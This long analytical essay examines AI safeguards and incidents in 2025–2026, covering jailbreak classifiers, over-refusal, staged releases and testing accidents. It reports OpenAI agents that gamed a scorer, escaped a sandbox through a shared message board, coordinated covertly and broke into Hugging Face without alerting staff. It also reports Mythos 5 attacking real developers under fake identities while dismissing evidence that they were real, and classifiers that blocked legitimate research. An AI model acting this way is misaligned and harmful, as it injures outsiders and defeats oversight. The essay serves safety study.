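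Testing a safeguard can take longer than training it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5, and the company returned it to service 19 days later with a new classifier. Free Press Journal reports that the classifier, which government researchers had tested, blocked a technique described in an Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

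Neither safeguard removes the dangerous knowledge from the weights, so both offer little protection if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous subject, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

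The team began with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote allowed and forbidden requests and answers, which the team translated and rephrased to add variety. The team used these examples to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through, and customers don't have to wait for a check of the whole text. To cover a new danger, the team can add a rule and generate more examples.

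The study's two best-known results come from different systems, the first of which was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's article about the study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 of them were active and spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical.

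The second system was cheaper, and the team tested it on 10,000 attacks written by a language model. Claude's refusal training alone blocked 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%. The test included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% understates how well refusal training works in ordinary use. OpenAI later reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a different test, which suggests that refusal training can do much better.

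Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have repaired them. But a real attacker might have much longer than a week, and wouldn't report the method to Anthropic afterwards.

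### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version with published measurements, which was tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Since the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a larger classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The system then combines the two scores. False alarms in the first stage do little harm because they only send an exchange to the second stage for a closer look.

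| | Prototype (2025) | Improved version (2025) | Two-stage version with probe (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | No universal jailbreak found | Over 95% of 10,000 automated attacks blocked | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Requests refused | Too many for practical use | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of all requests |
| Extra computing | Too much for practical use | 23.7% | About 1% |
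| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours | Automated tests only | 1,736 hours |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates 1% extra computing for the larger model, Claude Opus 4. The reduction from 23.7% is the clearest improvement. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this is less certain because the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of requests, so on that measure refusals fell by about a third.

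The new study also doesn't report a share of attacks blocked that can be compared with the earlier 95%. It counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the new system were as vulnerable as the older design, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably stronger, but one discovery is too few to estimate by how much. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed a great deal of effort and automated tools.

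A successful attack can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

### Switching on a safeguard before proving the danger

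When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger protections, called ASL-3 in its policy at the time. These included constitutional classifiers and tighter security for the model's weights. The policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

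Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models, and that a firm answer would take more study. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than previous models.

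There is a good case for acting on this kind of evidence when the safeguard is cheap and reversible. If later research shows that the model is harmless, the company can switch the classifier off, having only paid to run it and frustrated some customers. A company that waits for proof can't take back any dangerous answers the model gives in the meantime.

The more a safeguard costs, the more evidence the company needs that the model is dangerous before the safeguard is worth running. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. If half of that goes to answering customers, a classifier that added 23.7% to the cost of answering them would cost about $1.2 billion a quarter, and one that added 1% would cost about $50 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model without safeguards would do $10 billion of harm in a quarter, and that either classifier would prevent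 half of it. The expensive classifier would then be worth running only if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded about 24%, compared with about 1% for the cheap one. These assumptions are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm false alarms would do to customers, which would raise both thresholds.

This reasoning justifies switching on the classifier but not necessarily releasing the model. Anthropic sold the model without knowing how dangerous it would be if the classifier failed, and adjusting the classifier afterwards could not have undone the resulting harm. A company that takes such a precaution also has to research whether it was needed, or it will never have a reason to remove it.

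### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

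The participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. People with AI models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at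 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The result is still mildly reassuring about Opus 4, since more than four of the 77 would probably have finished if the unguarded model could turn novices into competent virologists. But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter for a catastrophic risk. For the three core tasks together, the plausible range extended to a 2.35-fold increase, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 15%.

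The trial's implications for later models are less clear. Participants struggled most to get accurate help with assembling DNA, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised models make fewer mistakes there. People are also getting better at using AI, and models can now plan and carry out long tasks instead of only answering questions. For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it, and a better chatbot wouldn't necessarily remove that obstacle. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

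The study also does not cover trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked misuse of its models, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. This is evidence that people attempt such misuse, but not that they would have succeeded.

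Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after the release of Opus 4, when developers had already released newer models. If Anthropic had waited for a trial like this before switching on its classifiers, the evidence would have come too late for Opus 4. The trial gives Anthropic some reason to doubt that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but little reason to remove them from later models.

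### False alarms and legitimate work

Dangerous requests presumably make up much less than 0.05% of the total, so even a classifier that refuses only 0.05% of requests will block mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous. The classifier blocks 5,000, so even if it catches all 100 dangerous requests, 98% of those it blocks are harmless. For most of the people affected, this is a small nuisance. It is worse for researchers in subjects such as virology, who may be blocked repeatedly.

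Claude Fable 5 had broader classifiers when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic said they did this in less than 5% of sessions and admitted that they sometimes flagged harmless requests, according to Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. A session may contain many requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but it suggests that far more customers noticed the safeguards.

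In biology, Anthropic began with a very broad classifier so that it could release Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise one. As a result, biologists with harmless questions got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic could offer the full model to vetted users, but everyone else had to wait for the classifier to improve.

A separate set of limits on Fable 5 restricted work on developing frontier language models, and Anthropic at first hid them from users. After complaints, it apologised and made them visible (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had hidden them because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026). A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But users who don't know they have received a worse answer can't complain, rephrase the question or switch to another model. A researcher might also publish a result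 without realising the model had been held back. Visible limits are fairer, though Anthropic warned that they might produce more false alarms while it refined them.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". They have affected at least one safety researcher. Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, has reported that Fable's guardrails flagged some of the infrastructure work for his pretraining research, especially when he wanted to analyse how efficiently his chips were running. He had no trouble using the model to launch and monitor training runs, and didn't yet know how much he would lose by falling back to a weaker model. But he said this was the first time such guardrails might materially affect his safety research.

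The safeguards may have worked as intended. Anthropic describes them on a help page as "intentionally broad" and lists distributed training infrastructure among the subjects they cover. O'Brien needs to train models efficiently for the same technical reasons as a company building a more dangerous model, so a classifier that looks only at the task can't tell them apart. More accurate detection wouldn't solve this, because the difference is who is asking and why. Anthropic has said it is starting to consider how much it trusts an account, which could help established researchers more than newcomers.

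The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block. This is a sensible protection, since a dangerous request can arrive in a file, but the user may have little idea what went wrong.

### The hold on new releases

In November 2026, Amodei explained that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause pushed back some launches, and Amodei counted it among the company's "costly delays". Rojas reports that the newest models available to customers were still Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

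The same classifier can be good enough for one model and too weak for the next. If each successful misuse of the new model does ten times as much harm, a classifier that let through 1% of attempts must now let through only 0.1% to keep the expected harm the same. The company may not learn that its classifier is too weak until it tests the new model, after paying for most or all of the training.

Every week of waiting then costs far more than running the classifier for a week. The earlier rough estimate of $780 million in lost sales for a six-week delay works out to $130 million a week, enough to pay for about eight months of the cheap classifier. Waiting would still cost far more if the true figure were much lower.

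A company can avoid some of this delay by writing the rules and generating the training examples before the new model exists. Cunningham and colleagues say that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier rather than on the model behind it, so testers can learn a good deal by attacking a new classifier attached to an old model. Only the probe has to wait for the new model, because it reads that model's internal activations, and it takes little compute to train.

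Anthropic could also have released its new models behind much broader classifiers, as it did with Fable 5 in biology. That would have brought in revenue sooner but caused more false alarms for customers. Broader classifiers would make the models safe to release only if they also stopped skilled attackers.

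## Harm caused before release

A classifier protects people only while it is running, and testers usually switch it off to find out what a model can do. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI had switched off its hacking safeguards. (An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so a check before release would not have applied to it.

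### A message board that began in training

OpenAI's agents work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. In spring 2026, they could still reach a shared server inside the company to install software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't get and left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the server, partly by using what others had posted on it.

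OpenAI's August technical report shows how often its staff noticed something wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet | Failed to escalate the problem effectively | About six weeks before the break-in |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff found the board | Let the test continue | 14 days before |
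| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | Rebuilt the server and restarted the tests | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | Stopped the tests | 8 days after it began |

The leaders who handled the outage in July saw that the server had been hacked but didn't realise that agents were using it to communicate. Rebuilding the server wiped the board as a side effect. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had started a new board by a different method. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of these agents while the first board was in use, and later found that training had rewarded some improvised communication of this kind.

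Agents had therefore been using such boards for 60 days when the break-in began, apart from the short interruption in July. The evidence for the first eight weeks comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators' remit excluded the earlier incidents in training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also let the agents work for much longer than its products allow, which made them more likely to look for a way around a task they couldn't solve.

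On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help, and the new board grew quickly. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

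Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. They had read that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent obtained its flag, so they didn't rely on these flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the flags would have worked. But hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. One agent handed out assignments, and others ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information.

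The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and used them, along with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its servers. They also gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the solutions off the internet wouldn't have removed the main reason for the attack.

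Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a later episode in which agents attacked the company's research computers. Without that episode, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done elsewhere.

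The agent counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

### The checks that could have worked

In the earlier formula, R is zero for a check that comes after the harm. A gate at release therefore can't prevent harm that arises in training, testing or internal use, however good its test is. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its research wouldn't have helped either, because staff can test the model during the wait. To prevent this kind of harm, a check has to run while the agents are working.

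OpenAI already had suitable automatic monitors, which read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in many training runs and in most internal coding. It had not extended them to these hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident.

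A day's warning is also much less than the two weeks that OpenAI had after 27 June. The on-call staff knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, but they had no rule requiring them to stop the test. K, the loss from acting on an alarm, would have been roughly the cost of running the test again, so a company could afford many false alarms. The loss assumed earlier for holding back a finished model was $300 million.

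OpenAI could also have removed the 198 unsolved tasks, but some of them may just be very hard, and hard tasks are useful for measuring the next model. A better solution is to let an agent report that a task seems broken and to reward it for stopping. OpenAI says it is now training its models this way.

Intervening may have been cheapest even earlier, while the model was learning to cheat. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model tried to probe its surroundings more often as training went on. In one case, an agent broke into the place where the correct answer was stored, copied the answer and received a high score.

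Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how much time it can take to fix training problems early. In February, the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its reward during reinforcement learning. It went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, fixed the tasks and resumed, losing three days of training. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair the system behind them, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems.

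Anthropic then tested what happens without such repairs by training a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, and it behaved worse than every other model in the comparison. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, though the attacks were simulated. It doesn't show that careful training is enough to prevent it, because Anthropic's own models had also attacked real systems.

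### Claude Mythos 5 on the open internet

Two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, the UK's AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. To measure what a capable attacker could do, AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape, and had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

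In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, only four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 July, general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A monitor watching the test in real time could have blocked the behaviour sooner, but AISI didn't have one. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and a mistake in some prompts made the task look impossible to complete within the rules. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider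 open internet access as models improved.

It is hard to say whether Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it wrote that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation.

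After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems. It later found a fourth, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An outside partner had built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

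Anthropic at first treated these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now counts both the biased reasoning and the recklessness as alignment failures.

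This is a problem for safeguards that rely on reading a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new monitors, which block dangerous actions before they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests. Newer models also behave better, but they still take harmful actions in tests. In a simulated hacking task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

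### When testing is the source of the harm

To measure the most a model can do, testers have to create conditions that make an accident more likely, such as missing safeguards, hard tasks and plenty of time. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software used in its commercial product. But a test with those protections in place wouldn't show what an attacker could do after getting around them.

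Companies also run so many tests that rare accidents become likely. If one run in 10,000 ended in an attack on an outsider, a company that launched 30,000 independent runs would have a 95% chance of at least one attack. The three incidents that Anthropic found in its first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts. Open internet access makes an attack far more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

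In the earlier formula, m should therefore include a test's expected harm as well as its running cost. With the invented figures, the test after training was worth about $310 million. Suppose it also has a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. This adds $20 million to m and lowers the test's value to about $290 million. The test is still well worth running, and any precaution that removes the danger for less than $20 million is worth taking.

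The companies' changes give some idea of what such precautions cost, mostly in time. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models, both in-house and by outsiders, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It also scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as serious. Tests of unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards now have to follow its new rules:

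- The sandbox should have no internet access unless the test needs it.
- Before the test, testers should ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision.
- They should confirm that the task is solvable.
- The prompt should set limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "you do not have internet access", which may be false.
- A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

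Most of these safeguards are cheap, although cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring. AISI (2026) argues in its October follow-up that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

OpenAI's response was more disruptive. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they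 can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had existed on 27 June and the alert had counted as one of the most severe, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's sandbox had already been tested, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. An independent monitor and a quick way to stop a run are useful because they don't depend on the sandbox being free of such flaws.

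### Rules for testing and internal use

The safety frameworks described earlier cover some internal use, but what they allow a company to do with a model depends on test results. They gave little protection against the models that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack took place during the test that was meant to produce those results.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

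Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but it isn't obvious that the break-in would count. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this significantly raises catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records of their work, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than its staff.

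California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline gives this claim some support, since staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier. OpenAI can argue that this was the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation, so nobody had experience of where such warnings might lead. The next company to make that argument will have a much weaker case. A successful lawsuit would make developers pay for harm whose costs they can now mostly leave to others, but only after the harm has happened.

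The EU may act too. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. But some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), an article on The Next Web.

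Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to put on the market. It is weaker for Mythos 5 if any of the partners Anthropic was already supplying by the end of August were in the EU. A broad reading of the exemption would leave developers freest at the stage when they run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. But under a narrow reading, a company that faces penalties for accidents in testing might test less or take longer to disclose what went wrong.

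METR's proposal would make it easier to learn from accidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log them and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR's work with Redwood at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, a small amount for a company of that size. But OpenAI chose to invite the two groups, and another company could choose not to. OpenAI also set the scope and had the final say on what non-public information they could publish.

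## Releasing a model to a few users first

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group of users, watches what happens, and widens access later. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still change course, and few customers depend on the model yet. In the earlier formula, this keeps R high and K fairly low.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only its smallest version, with 124 million weights. The company feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

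OpenAI's report on the release, by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, describes what the company learned in those nine months. In a Cornell survey, readers rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. Because the smaller version was already public, OpenAI only had to judge how much the full model would add, which seemed to be very little.

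Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that outside researchers couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Because anyone could download each version, OpenAI could have stopped the release at any step but couldn't have withdrawn the versions it had already released. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead kept the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners controlled.

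### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse of these skills, so it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

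The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source software groups.

The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both projects fixed the flaws.

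In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is better evidence of a benefit than the partners' total, because it counts flaws that were fixed. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

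The project ran in this form for six months. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the project's members into a programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply to join. Its members can use newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Its dashboard for this work (Anthropic, 2026) showed the following totals on 2 November. They cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

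| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The first reason is weaker now because many of the reports are older than the 90 days Anthropic's policy normally gives maintainers.

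Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was suspicious of the early figures and objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm what it knew and when. But they can't judge from the fingerprint how serious the flaw is.

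Some of the flaws are less serious than Anthropic's model rated them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, while its detailed list showed only 202.

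Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the reviewed findings are real, partly because the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. The withdrawals are weak evidence, because *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company also withdraws entries when it edits and relists them. But the 90% is a poor guide to how much safer the software became, because, according to the same page, it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

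### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from the White House's science and technology policy office and the National Cyber Director's staff. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

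On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving the companies one by one. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

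In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and objected to making such a process "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the government, and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If the changes improved the safeguards, the 13 days were probably worthwhile, but Altman didn't say what had changed. He also had good reason to be polite about officials who could affect OpenAI's next release.

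Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved OpenAI's release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

### Thirty days of government access

The official was referring to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. It was a milder version of a draft that he had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement with several steps:

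1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
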